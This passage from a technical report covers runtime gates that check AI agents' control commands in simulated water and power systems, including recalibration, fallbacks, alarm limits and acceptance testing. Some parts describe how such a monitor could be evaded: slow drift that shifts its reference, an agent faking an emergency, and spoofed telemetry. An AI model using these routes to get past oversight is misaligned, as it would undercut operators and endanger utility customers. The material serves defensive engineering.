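Without the guard, the reference learned the ten-hour attack as normal, which lowered FuSAGNet's AUC on the water-treatment data from 0.848 to 0.709. With the guard, the AUC rose to 0.920. TranAD's AUC stayed at 0.391 even with the guard. The guard also resumes updating after a day at most, so a longer attack can still affect the reference, and a slow one may never trigger the guard. An agent that runs a pump half a percentage point faster every week could move the reference a long way without any single week looking suspicious. Engineers can catch this by comparing each new reference with the first approved one as well as with the previous one.

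Even a little contamination matters when the target false-alarm rate is low. If 1% of the calibration cases are faults with very high scores, a gate with a 1% target has its threshold among those faults' scores and releases nearly everything that scores lower. Martinez Gil and colleagues require past data that are "ideally" free of anomalies, and note that a known share of anomalies can inflate a p-value by up to that share.

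Independent measurements can help separate faults from harmless change. *Cross-Layered Distributed Data-Driven Framework for Enhanced Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Security* (Starke, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2021) combines grid measurements with the timing of network messages in a simulated 118-bus grid. Its detector updates its statistics as the grid's state changes. False measurements injected by an attacker also disturb the message traffic, whereas a dry summer doesn't, so the timing data could help engineers decide which periods to exclude from the reference. A flow test can likewise help them identify a worn pump and exclude its data.

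### How the gate narrows its own data

Leaving every flagged case out of the update, as some automatic threshold-adjustment methods do, removes a gate's most unusual acceptable actions along with the bad ones. Suppose a gate flags 1% of acceptable proposals, and engineers recalibrate it every month using only the proposals it released. The new threshold cuts 1% off a distribution that has already lost its most unusual 1%, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1.99%. After 12 recalibrations it is 12.2%, although neither the plant nor the agent has changed.

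Engineers can prevent this by reviewing the held proposals and returning the acceptable ones to the calibration set. The gate has logged the scores needed for calibration, but nobody knows what the held commands would have done. As in a trial period, the plant also never enters the states those commands would have led to. A model refitted to these records therefore has little data for judging similar proposals, and an agent that learns from executed commands will tend to stop proposing commands like the held ones, including the good ones. Where a simulation shows that a held command is harmless, an operator could release it under supervision and record the result.

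### A recalibration procedure

The following procedure is an engineering proposal based on these findings, not a tested standard. The numbers are for a gate that has a 1% false-alarm rate and checks one proposed action every five minutes.

1. Trigger. Start a review after any planned change to the equipment, the sensors, the network or the agent. Also start one if the gate flags more than 33 or fewer than 9 proposals in a week, or if the block medians or a martingale cross their limits. With independent proposals, chance alone would take the weekly count outside that range about once in four years. Real proposals are correlated, so the trial period should show whether the range has to be wider.
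2. Diagnosis. Freeze all automatic updates and find a physical cause, such as wear that a flow test confirms. If nobody can find one, treat the change as a possible fault and leave the gate as it is. Otherwise choose the least intrusive remedy that fits the cause.
3. Data. Use reviewed cases from after the change, including the acceptable proposals that the gate held back. Leave out periods with known or suspected faults, and keep separate blocks for fitting, calibration and testing. If there are too few cases for the target rate, accept a higher rate for now or have operators approve the commands.
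4. Approval. Have an engineer who knows the process and the person responsible for the gate both sign off the cause, the data and the new settings. The agent must have no write access to any of them.
5. Trial run. Let the new version score live proposals for two weeks while the old one still decides. It should flag about 40 of some 4,000 acceptable proposals. Run the archive of known faults through both versions, and reject the new one if it misses faults that the old one caught, unless the engineers can justify each miss.
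6. Rollback. Store every version of the model, reference, calibration set and threshold together, because a threshold is meaningless with another model's scores. Decide in advance which results will bring the old version back, and let the operator on shift make the switch. The same switch is useful when a crew replaces the worn pump, since the usual speed then returns to 60% and the old reference may fit again.

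## What to do with a flagged action

If the gate blocks the command to run pump 2 at 92% and nobody has chosen a fallback, the pump's controller follows its default, which may be to keep the old speed or to stop the pump. Blocking a command is therefore also a control action, and it can do more harm than the blocked command would have.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) shows how harmful inaction can be on a simulated power grid under attack. The full controller, which simulates candidate actions before it picks one, completed 706 scenarios, while a controller that never acted completed 152. The full controller includes a program that reschedules generators. When that program ran alone, it completed only 70 scenarios, mostly because its changes were infeasible. Replacing a flagged action with an unchecked one can thus be worse than doing nothing.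 The researchers developed and tested the controller on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the figure of 706.

All the trials in this section are simulations. The limits on alarms come from industry practice.

### Holding the last setpoint

The simplest fallback is to keep the last accepted setpoint. It is safe for as long as the plant would stay within its limits at that setpoint, and engineers can often calculate how long that is. A reservoir with surface area $A$ and level $h$ reaches its overflow level $h_{\max}$ after

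$$t = \frac{A\,(h_{\max}-h)}{q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}}.$$

A reservoir with a surface area of 2,000 square metres and 40 centimetres to spare overflows in four hours if 200 cubic metres an hour more flows in than out. A hold that begins at 02:40 does no harm for the next few commands, but the reservoir overflows at 06:40 if the hold is still in place. Each hold therefore needs an expiry time, calculated for the lowest outflow the engineers expect, and a second fallback for when it expires.

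The kind of value the gate holds also matters. If it holds a level setpoint, the ordinary controller can still adjust the pump, so the hold is usually safe for a long time. If it holds a pump speed, the flow no longer follows demand. If it holds a battery's charging power, the battery keeps filling. At full power, the storage on Bahi and Masrur's simulated feeder would go from empty to full in about two hours.

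### Switching to a proven controller

If a frozen command isn't safe for long enough, another controller has to take over. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. Simplex combines an unverified high-performance controller (here, the agent), a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that switches control of the plant between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design a separate switching rule for each system.

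The monitor has to switch while the backup can still rescue the plant. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits, and $F(x,a)$ the set of states the plant might reach by the next decision if the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The agent may keep control only if

$$F(x,a) \subseteq R.$$

Suppose the backup stops the pump when the reservoir is nearly full. At full speed the level rises 30 centimetres an hour, the monitor decides every five minutes, and the pump takes up to five minutes to stop. The level can therefore rise another five centimetres after a decision, so the backup has to take over at least five centimetres below the overflow level.

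A normality score doesn't measure how close the plant is to the edge of $R$. The plant can easily recover from an unusual pump speed when the reservoir is half full, but even a normal speed can cause an overflow when the level is three centimetres from the top. It therefore makes sense to switch to the backup both when the gate flags a command and when the plant nears the edge of $R$, even if the command is ordinary.

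The agent can keep control only in states that engineers have verified the backup can handle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prepare several backup controllers for mobile robots and calculate during operation which states each can handle under the current conditions, so that the agent can keep control in more situations. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid needless switches.

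The backup should also have little in common with the agent. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is that identical copies share a software fault. The established defence is to use different designs. An older version of the same agent is therefore a poor backup, as is a controller that reads the same broken level sensor.

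Control shouldn't return to the agent after a single normal proposal, because the plant might then switch between the agent and the backup every few minutes. A utility could keep the backup running the plant until the agent has made acceptable proposals for an hour.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies such a handover to simulated local grids. If several neural networks disagree too much about what the agent's action will lead to, a conventional optimisation program chooses the action instead. Zhang sets the threshold using held-out situations in which the agent did clearly worse than a reference controller. With $e_s$ for the disagreement in situation $s$ and $\epsilon$ for the share of such situations that the fallback may miss, the threshold is the $\epsilon$ quantile of their scores:

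$$\tau = \hat Q_\epsilon\bigl(\{e_s : s \text{ went badly}\}\bigr).$$

With $\epsilon = 5\%$, the fallback takes over in about 95% of situations like these. This rule fixes the detection rate, whereas the thresholds described earlier fix the false-alarm rate. It therefore doesn't limit how often the fallback takes over when the agent is doing well. The rule suits a plant with a good fallback and plenty of recorded failures. Zhang's fallback minimises only the cost of the current step, so it can't save battery energy for the evening.

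### Asking the agent again

An agent that erred because its inputs were wrong may produce a sound command once those inputs are corrected. GridAnchor, Bahi and Masrur's checker for a chain of three agents, replaces each flagged forecast with the last accepted value of the same quantity and reruns the voltage estimator. It replaces any voltages that are still flagged with its own reconstructions. The dispatcher then gets one more try if any of its inputs have changed.

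There is little evidence so far that the second try helps. When Bahi and Masrur left it out in one run of their closed-loop trial, voltages stayed within limits and the amount of renewable energy curtailed barely changed. Only 3 of 257 wrong forecasts and estimates led to an unsafe action, and most unsafe actions came from the dispatcher's own mistakes.

Old values can also be bad substitutes. In a test on separate days, the researchers replaced flagged voltages with the last accepted ones. These were so out of date that the system needed a much larger safety margin and held back 1,434 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 158 for a controller with access to the true state of the grid.

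Asking the agent again without correcting its inputs is riskier, because each different answer is another chance for a bad action to pass the gate. Suppose the gate catches 81.4% of bad proposals, as GridAnchor did at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the agent's attempts are independent and all bad. The chance that at least one passes is 19% with a single attempt, 34% with one retry and 46% with two. One retry with corrected inputs seems a sensible limit.

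### Changing the action as little as possible

If the dispatcher's message is still flagged, GridAnchor repairs the action. It looks for the action $u$ closest to the proposal $u_D$ that keeps every predicted voltage within limits:

$$\min_u\;(u-u_D)^{\mathsf T}W(u-u_D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_{\min}+m \le v+S_p\,\Delta p(u) \le v_{\max}-m.$$

The residuals described earlier use the same predicted voltages, $v + S_p\,\Delta p(u)$. The matrix $W$ puts changes to different devices on a common scale, and $m$ is a safety margin. The action must also stay within the limits of the batteries and generators. If no action meets the voltage limits, the program allows a violation but penalizes it heavily.

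Repair, which replaces a flagged action with the nearest permitted one, works best when the agent is almost right. If the agent reverses a sign and tries to discharge a battery that should be charging, the nearest permitted action may still discharge it. The voltages would stay within limits, but the battery would be empty at the evening peak.

The margin is necessary because the actual voltages $v_n(u)$ never quite match the prediction. The largest error at any bus is

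$$\delta(u)=\max_n\,\bigl|\,v_n(u)-v_n-(S_p\,\Delta p(u))_n\bigr|.$$

Bahi and Masrur used a conformal quantile to set the margin, aiming to cover this error in 95% of repairs. They first calculated 4,124 errors by repairing artificial bad proposals, using clean voltage estimates. This gave a margin of about 35 volts on the 20,000-volt feeder, but in the calibration runs it covered the error at only 33.2% of the repaired steps.

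The clean data were misleading because repairs happen only after something has been flagged, when the voltage estimates are worse than usual. Errors from clean data therefore aren't exchangeable with errors at repaired steps. At the repaired steps on the test days, the median error in the estimates was 55 volts, while the simplified grid model contributed only about one volt.

The researchers therefore recalculated the margin from the errors at 319 repaired steps in the calibration runs. The new margin was 134 volts and covered the error in 95.6% of 293 repairs on the test days. When the forecasts or estimates contained errors, it covered only 84.0%. The 33.2% and the 95.6% come from different days, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Engineers who tune any fallback on quiet days risk the same mistake.

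### GridAnchor's closed-loop trial

In the closed-loop trial, the agents ran the simulated feeder for 16 test days, four from each season. The researchers injected about 126 errors per run and repeated the trial with three random seeds. The table counts bus-steps (one bus during one 15-minute step), and a run has about 149,000 of them. "Curtailed" energy is renewable generation that the system held back.

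| Protection | Bus-steps outside the voltage band | Faulty actions executed per run | Curtailed energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Filter that corrects every action | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Power-flow simulation, with repair | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 |
| Classical grid-state estimation, with repair | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 |
| Repeated models, with repair | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 |
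| Autoencoder, with repair | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 |
| Controller that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

Without protection, about 100 bus-steps per run were outside the voltage band. In the worst case, a wrong unit or scale in one command pushed seven buses above the 21,000-volt limit, to as much as 21,340 volts. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage in the same step was 20,860 volts.

The filter applies the repair to every action, so it needs no detector or threshold. It prevented every violation, but it curtailed 17.3 megawatt-hours more than GridAnchor, and operation over the 16 days cost about €7,500 more. It also doesn't identify which agent failed. A utility with little renewable energy to lose might reasonably accept the extra cost to avoid needing a detector.

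When the simple detectors used GridAnchor's repair and margin, none of their results differed from GridAnchor's by a statistically significant amount over the 16 days. One of them, the power-flow simulation, had been the worst method at ranking errors in the earlier comparison, largely because it didn't check forecasts, yet it protected the grid almost as well as GridAnchor. Forecast errors rarely led to unsafe actions, so missing them did little harm. A utility should therefore compare detectors together with the fallback it will use, since the detector that ranks best on detection alone can be the wrong choice.

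Violations can still occur despite the zeros in the table. On 12 other days, which the researchers used to choose between versions of the system, the selected version left 0.0089% of bus-steps outside the band, compared with 0.3401% without protection.

### Referring the action to an operator

Some flagged actions need a person's judgement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes a monitor for learned agents that defend a simulated computer network. The monitor raises a flag when the network responds to an agent's action in a way that was improbable in the training data, so that human experts can take over.

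Operators need time to respond. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance for the process industries, allows an average of ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. Ten minutes is twice the interval between five-minute setpoints and two thirds of a 15-minute dispatch step. The plant therefore needs a fallback while the operator decides, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

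The table matches the fallbacks to the time available. Apart from the computing time and the ten minutes, it is engineering judgement.

| Time before the plant needs a command | Fallbacks that fit | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| A few milliseconds | Clip the command to a fixed limit, or switch to a backup controller | The backup is already running and up to date |
| Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Repair the action | A good model and margin. GridAnchor's check and repair took 9.3 milliseconds in the median case. |
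| Five minutes | Correct the inputs and ask the agent once more | An agent that answers in time, and a fallback if the gate flags the second answer |
| 15 minutes or more | Refer the action to an operator | A safe hold or a backup for the first ten minutes, and an operator who isn't busy |

Holding the last setpoint takes no time at all, so it fits every row, provided the hold is safe until the next decision.

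### How many alarms an operator can handle

The IChemE Safety Centre also lists targets from the alarm-management standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users. In steady operation, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two is poor. During an upset, the operator should receive no more than ten in any ten minutes. A higher rate is an "alarm flood", and the system should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

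According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the same documents say an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. The magazine adds that people can cope with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. These 2021 figures predate the 2024 fourth edition of EEMUA's guide *Alarm Systems*, so a utility should check them against that edition.

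One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. If an agent proposes an action every five minutes, a gate with a 1% false-alarm rate adds about three alarms a day, or 2% of that total. But the IChemE Safety Centre also wants the ten most frequent alarms together to make up less than 1% of the alarm load, and this gate alone would exceed that. With 50 such agents, false alarms from their gates would take up all 144 of the operator's daily alarms.

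These averages also don't show the worst hours. If a burst main leads to 12 flags in an hour, the gate alone reaches the long-term maximum alarm rate while other alarms are coming in. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators need a good alarm system most during an upset, which is also when most alarm systems fail.

A utility can reduce this load without changing the threshold. The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. A brief hold that the fallback resolves doesn't meet this definition, so the utility can log it without raising an alarm. Flags with the same cause can share one alarm, which should show the proposed action, the fallback in force and how long that fallback will remain safe.

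### Whether stopping an agent on unfamiliar inputs makes it safer

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Can you trust your Agent?* and knew of no earlier work on it. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 attempts with each change. They defined a "critical event" as the box falling to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres.

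For each critical event, the researchers replayed the attempt and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments until the event no longer happened. This showed how many events a timely stop could have prevented.

| Change | Successes | Critical events | Preventable by freezing the arm | Share the best detector caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
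| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Box moving by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 | 32% |

The fallback, freezing the arm, could have prevented 151 of the 198 critical events. It failed most often when the box was moving by itself, because freezing the arm doesn't stop the box. Holding a pump command has the same weakness if the reservoir keeps filling.

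The detectors were the larger problem. All three looked good by the usual measure: on average, they had about a 0.9 chance of scoring an altered attempt above a normal one. But when Haider and colleagues counted only alarms that came early enough to prevent a critical event, the average detection rate was 52% to 65%, depending on the detector. The false-alarm rate was 81% to 85%. The detectors could detect a change but not whether it was dangerous. For example, the heavy box's extra weight shows only once the arm interacts with it.

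Later work supports this result, though none of it repeats the test on a real plant. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, using a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. The best method for detecting changes in how the lander responded to commands, which Haider and colleagues had also tested, was slow to react. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the study of transition scores described earlier, likewise notes that such alarms can trigger a fallback but can't guarantee safety.

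GridAnchor's trial had a better outcome, but its setup was different. The agents made injected errors under familiar conditions, and the fallback was a repair with a calibrated margin instead of a stop. Together, the studies suggest that intervening helps if the alarm comes early enough and the fallback suits the situation, but a good detection score doesn't show that either condition is met.

### When an emergency needs an unusual command

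The most serious objection to a gate is that emergencies call for unusual actions, and the gate holds those back. In the earlier example of a fire at 3 a.m., holding back the command to start every pump could leave the firefighters short of water.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how often flags are right and on how much each mistake costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of flags that are right, $H_r$ the harm from releasing a bad action and $H_h$ the harm from holding a good one. Holding is the better choice if

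$$\pi H_r > (1-\pi)H_h.$$

In the earlier example with one bad action in 1,000, only 7.5% of the flagged actions were bad. Holding a flagged action then makes sense if releasing a bad one does more than about 12 times as much harm as holding a good one. The difference is plausibly that large on a quiet night, when a hold does almost no harm. During a fire, holding a good action can do as much harm as releasing a bad one, and more of the flagged actions are likely to be good.

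The fastest emergency actions shouldn't pass through the gate. A protective relay disconnects a short-circuited power line, and a float switch stops a pump before a reservoir overflows. These devices have their own sensors and act directly on the equipment, so neither the agent nor the gate can delay them. But they mostly disconnect or stop equipment, which doesn't give the firefighters the extra water they need.

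Engineers can approve actions in advance for foreseeable emergencies. For example, the gate might release a command to start every pump when two independent sensors show low pressure in the mains. The condition must rely on signals that the agent can't write, or a faulty agent could declare an emergency to get its commands through. Fixed limits should still apply, and each approval should expire after a set time.

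Separate thresholds for emergencies are harder to justify, because there are too few past cases to calibrate them. A more practical option is to let the operator declare an emergency, after which the gate warns about unusual commands without holding them. Only fixed limits and simulations of a command's consequences would then block it, since they don't depend on how often the command has been used before.

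These measures don't cover an unforeseen emergency in which only an unusual command would help and no operator can respond in time. The gate may well make such an emergency worse, but only if the agent would have chosen the right command. Agents are least reliable under conditions they haven't trained on, as with the larger box in Haider and colleagues' robot arm experiment.

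## Testing the gate and finding what it lets through

Before a gate goes into service, someone at the utility has to accept or refuse it. That person needs test results from the utility's own plant as well as published figures. They should look first at how often the gate raises false alarms, since operators will switch off a gate that interrupts them too often, whatever it detects. They should then look at detection, delay and the effect on the plant. Engineers should freeze the model, the reference and the threshold from before the first test until the last one is over.

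### False alarms on later data

The test data must come from after the last day of data that engineers used for fitting or calibration. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows that splitting the data at random instead can understate false alarms. With a random split of recorded network traffic, three detectors each flagged 1.0% of normal traffic. The same detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.6% when their thresholds were set on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic.

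Counting false alarms takes little work. Engineers review every proposal the gate flags and count the acceptable ones. Nearly all released proposals are acceptable, so the total number of proposals is close enough to use as the denominator of the false alarm rate.

The measured false-alarm rate is less certain when the alarms come in bursts. Suppose a gate with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% scores 20,736 proposals from 72 days and raises 204 false alarms, a rate of 0.98%. If the alarms are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85% to 1.13%. But if they came in 17 bursts of 12, the test contains only 17 independent events, and the interval widens to about 0.57% to 1.6%. Engineers should therefore count bursts, or calculate the interval by resampling whole days.

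They also need a separate count for each regime, though for rare regimes the count is weak evidence. Twelve start-ups without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate per start-up is below 22%, so those commands should still require an operator's approval.

### How many quiet decisions prove a low rate

Some utilities will want proof of a much lower rate, such as one false alarm in 1,000 acceptable actions. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no alarm in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-f)^n$. A test without alarms supports a rate below $f$ with 95% confidence once this chance is at most 5%:

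$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions. The same reasoning applies to detection, counting missed bad actions instead of false alarms. The table gives the number of independent cases needed for 95% confidence.

| Claim | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
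| False-alarm rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Detection rate above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A gate with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would fail the 2,995-case test 95% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true rate of about one false alarm in 28,000 decisions. A utility should therefore set the pass mark well above the gate's target rate, for example at 2% for a target of 1%.

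Testing takes much longer when the proposals must be independent. An agent that proposes an action every five minutes makes 2,995 proposals in ten and a half days, but if only one proposal every six hours counts as independent, collecting that many takes two years.

### Detection at the same threshold

The next step is to test the gate on bad actions, using the threshold that passed the false-alarm test. These actions can come from the archive of real faults, commands written by engineers, and a simulator. Each type of error needs its own count. A gate that catches all 90 commands with wrong units but misses all ten repeated old commands has a detection rate of 90%, yet it offers no protection against repeated commands.

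The test should include the agent's ordinary mistakes as well as the ones engineers think up. In Bahi and Masrur's simulation, 17.3% of the forecaster's messages contained a load forecast outside the tolerance without any injected error. Their main comparison left out messages whose only errors were natural ones like these. When they counted those messages as errors, GridAnchor's average precision fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's fell from 0.837 to 0.489, so the autoencoder scored higher.

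GridAnchor flagged only 27% of the natural errors in load forecasts, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. A wrong forecast for one bus barely shows in the measurements taken at that moment. These misses rarely did harm in the simulation, but a utility can't assume the same of its own agent.

### Delay and the effect on the plant

A gate's delay is the number of bad commands that reach the equipment before the first hold. GridAnchor raised its first flag an average of 0.01 steps after an error began, but it missed 2.1% of the error episodes. An average delay leaves out such misses, so it is safer to measure the share of errors that the gate catches before a deadline. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a classification of detection scores, describes a score that counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within the anomaly's first $k$ time steps.

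The value of $k$ depends on the plant. If a wrong pump speed would make the reservoir overflow in an hour, and the backup controller needs ten minutes to prevent it, the alarm has to come within 50 minutes. At one proposal every five minutes, $k$ is 10. Engineers should also time the gate's slowest decisions on the hardware that will run it, because a command can arrive too late even if the gate is fast on average.

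In the closed-loop test, the agent runs a simulated plant twice, once with the gate and once without, under the same demand, weather and injected errors. The engineers compare limit violations, operating cost and time spent in the fallback. Some of the days should contain no errors, because any harm on those days comes from the gate.

Such a test needs more errors than one might expect, because many may be harmless. In Bahi and Masrur's closed-loop trial, 90% of the injected errors led to no faulty action even without protection. Each run had about 126 errors, of which only about 12 would have reached the equipment, for a total of roughly 37 over three runs. GridAnchor stopped them all, but even if they were independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

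A closed-loop test can also expose faults that a detection test can't. In one run, Bahi and Masrur kept the same detector but removed the safety margin from the program that repairs flagged actions. In that run, 0.0141% of bus-steps left the voltage band, compared with none when the margin was in place.

### Point adjustment

A vendor may offer published scores instead of local tests. Many of those scores rely on point adjustment, a rule that credits a detector with catching every reading in an anomaly if it flags any one of them. One alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but the rule makes it very easy to get credit for detecting long anomalies.

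A recording might contain 400,000 normal readings and a ten-hour attack of 36,000 readings. A detector that flags one reading in 1,000 at random will flag about 400 normal readings and 36 from the attack. Its detection rate is 0.1%, and 8% of its flags are right, which gives an F1 score of 0.002. Point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if any one of them is flagged, so the 36 correct flags become 36,000. The detection rate rises to 100%, the share of correct flags to 99%, and the F1 score to 0.99.

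This happens with real data too. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a detector that flagged 0.17% of readings at random had an adjusted F1 score of 0.96 on recordings from a water-distribution testbed, beating the study's best real detector. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) therefore recomputes the scores of two well-known detectors without the adjustment instead of quoting their published figures. A buyer can ask a vendor for scores computed without the adjustment.

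A stricter version of the rule gives credit for the whole anomaly only if the detector flags a minimum share of it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that requiring at least 20% lowered a random detector's score on artificial data from 0.90 to 0.28, and requiring at least 50% lowered it to 0.18. But researchers have not settled on a replacement, according to *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), and no single score works for all kinds of anomaly. Counts of false alarms, misses and late detections are easier to check.

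### Test data that leaked into training

A random split can leave near-copies of test records in the training data, which can raise a detector's score considerably. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) used traffic from networked devices to compare a random split with one that kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test data. With one set of input variables, the random split raised the detection rate from 79.7% to 93.7%. Most of the attack recordings also contained normal traffic, so the random split put pieces of the same session in both the training and test data.

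*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, finds that randomly splitting data into training and test sets is a recurring weakness in that field. It adds that splitting by time can still leak information if a sliding window straddles the boundary between the two sets, or if engineers scale the variables using averages from the whole recording.

A subtler problem is that a detector can score well by recognizing the conditions under which the data was recorded. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested its detector with four ways of splitting the data, each stricter than the one before. Even the strictest could not remove the effect of having recorded each class of data in its own session, so the paper treats its detection figures as an upper bound. A utility would have the same problem if it recorded normal operation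 in summer and staged all its faults during one week in January, because the gate could score well by detecting cold weather.

### Thresholds and results picked afterwards

Engineers who choose a threshold after seeing the test results give the gate information that it won't have in service. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) classes this as data snooping, along with using the test data to choose between versions of a model. The practice has a legitimate use in research. Shi and colleagues needed the test recording's labels to compare detectors at an actual false-alarm rate of 1%, and they call those results retrospective. An acceptance test needs the threshold that the gate will use in service.

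Picking the best of many attempts also inflates a detector's score. Lyu ran detectors without any skill on 250 recordings and checked how often they came within 10% of the best real detector's score. Judged by AUC, a single attempt succeeded on 4% of the recordings, and the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 60%. Each recording contained only one anomaly, so the AUC of a meaningless score varies widely by luck. With the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision, the figures were 2% and 8%. The person accepting the gate should ask how many versions and training runs the developers tried before they picked this one.

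Scores can also rise without any fault. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault in runs that had none, because normal scores grew as a run went on. Comparing the later part of a run with the earlier part can therefore make a detector look better than it is. When they instead compared each faulty run with a fault-free twin at the same time step, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. At a waterworks, engineers should compare a fault staged at 18:00 with normal evenings, not with the quiet afternoon before it.

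### Ordinary commands at the wrong moment

Even after careful testing, the gate won't be able to distinguish some bad commands from good ones. For example, crews open a reservoir's drain valve at every cleaning. If the reference doesn't include the cleaning schedule, an agent's command to open the valve while the town is drawing water will still score as normal. Closing one of a hospital's two water mains for maintenance may also be routine, but closing both cuts off its water.

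An old message sent again is particularly hard to detect because all its values once belonged together. In Bahi and Masrur's comparison by error type, GridAnchor's average precision was lowest for these replays, at 0.224, compared with 0.438 for slow drifts and 0.577 for messages whose stated expectations contradicted the action. The check that runs several models on the current inputs scored above 0.93 for every type, since a fresh calculation doesn't repeat the delay. That check would score lower in service, because the comparison left out the slightly altered messages that caused all of its false alarms at a 1% rate.

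Training on examples of replays and drifts helps GridAnchor detect them. In one run, leaving drifts out of the training cut its average precision on drifts from 0.902 to 0.237, and leaving out replays cut its average precision on replays from 0.174 to 0.043. Even with drifts included, average precision on them ranged from 0.116 to 0.902 between training runs of the same design, so a utility has to test the exact copy it will install.

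GridAnchor detected 27% of the messages at a 1% false-alarm rate when drifts grew to eight times the normal spread, while the best of three simpler detectors caught all of them. Only 27% of the messages contained a value outside the tolerance, so GridAnchor's result is less bad than it looks. But small errors can add up, as with the agent described earlier that slowly drains a reservoir overnight.

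Bahi and Masrur recommend redundancy or a longer history for such cases. The gate could recompute the expected command from current readings and reject messages whose timestamps are too old. It could also compare totals, such as the water level at 06:00, with those from past mornings. For the drain valve, a physical interlock that lets it open only when the tank is out of service is more reliable than any score.

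### False inputs shared by the agent and the gate

Suppose the reservoir's level sensor reports 2.5 metres when the water is 3.4 metres deep. The agent proposes a fast pump speed, which is the usual response to a low reservoir. The gate reads the same sensor and approves the action. The reservoir overflows, even though neither the agent nor the gate miscalculated.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. The tests were 1,654 requests to let some installations export more power. Each request would bring the highest voltage either just above its upper limit (unsafe) or just below it (safe). None of the gates compared requests with past operation, but a gate that did would be exposed to the same false readings.

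One gate simulated the request, much as TwinGridShield does but with a full alternating-current calculation. It also ran bad-data tests, which look for measurements that contradict one another or the grid model. The gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones when the data was correct, but it approved 95% of the unsafe requests when telemetry from the solar installations was falsified. Bad-data tests can miss false readings that are consistent with each other.

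Xia's alternative rechecks the claim that matters, which is that the voltage will stay within its limit. For up to four places $j$, it takes a voltage reading $y_j$ from a customer's smart meter, which reports over a separate channel. It adds the rise $\Delta\hat v_j$ that the simulation predicts and requires

$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le V_{\max}.$$

The gate may then make a quarter or half of the requested change and check that the voltages respond as predicted. The table compares this design with simpler ones.

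| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified telemetry | Safe requests refused, correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Claim rechecked with new readings from the suspect channel | 82% | 18% |
| Independent meters compared with the estimated voltages | 58% | 4% |
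| Claim rechecked with independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Claim rechecked, followed by a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Corruption tuned to the independent gate raised its share of approved unsafe requests to 20%.

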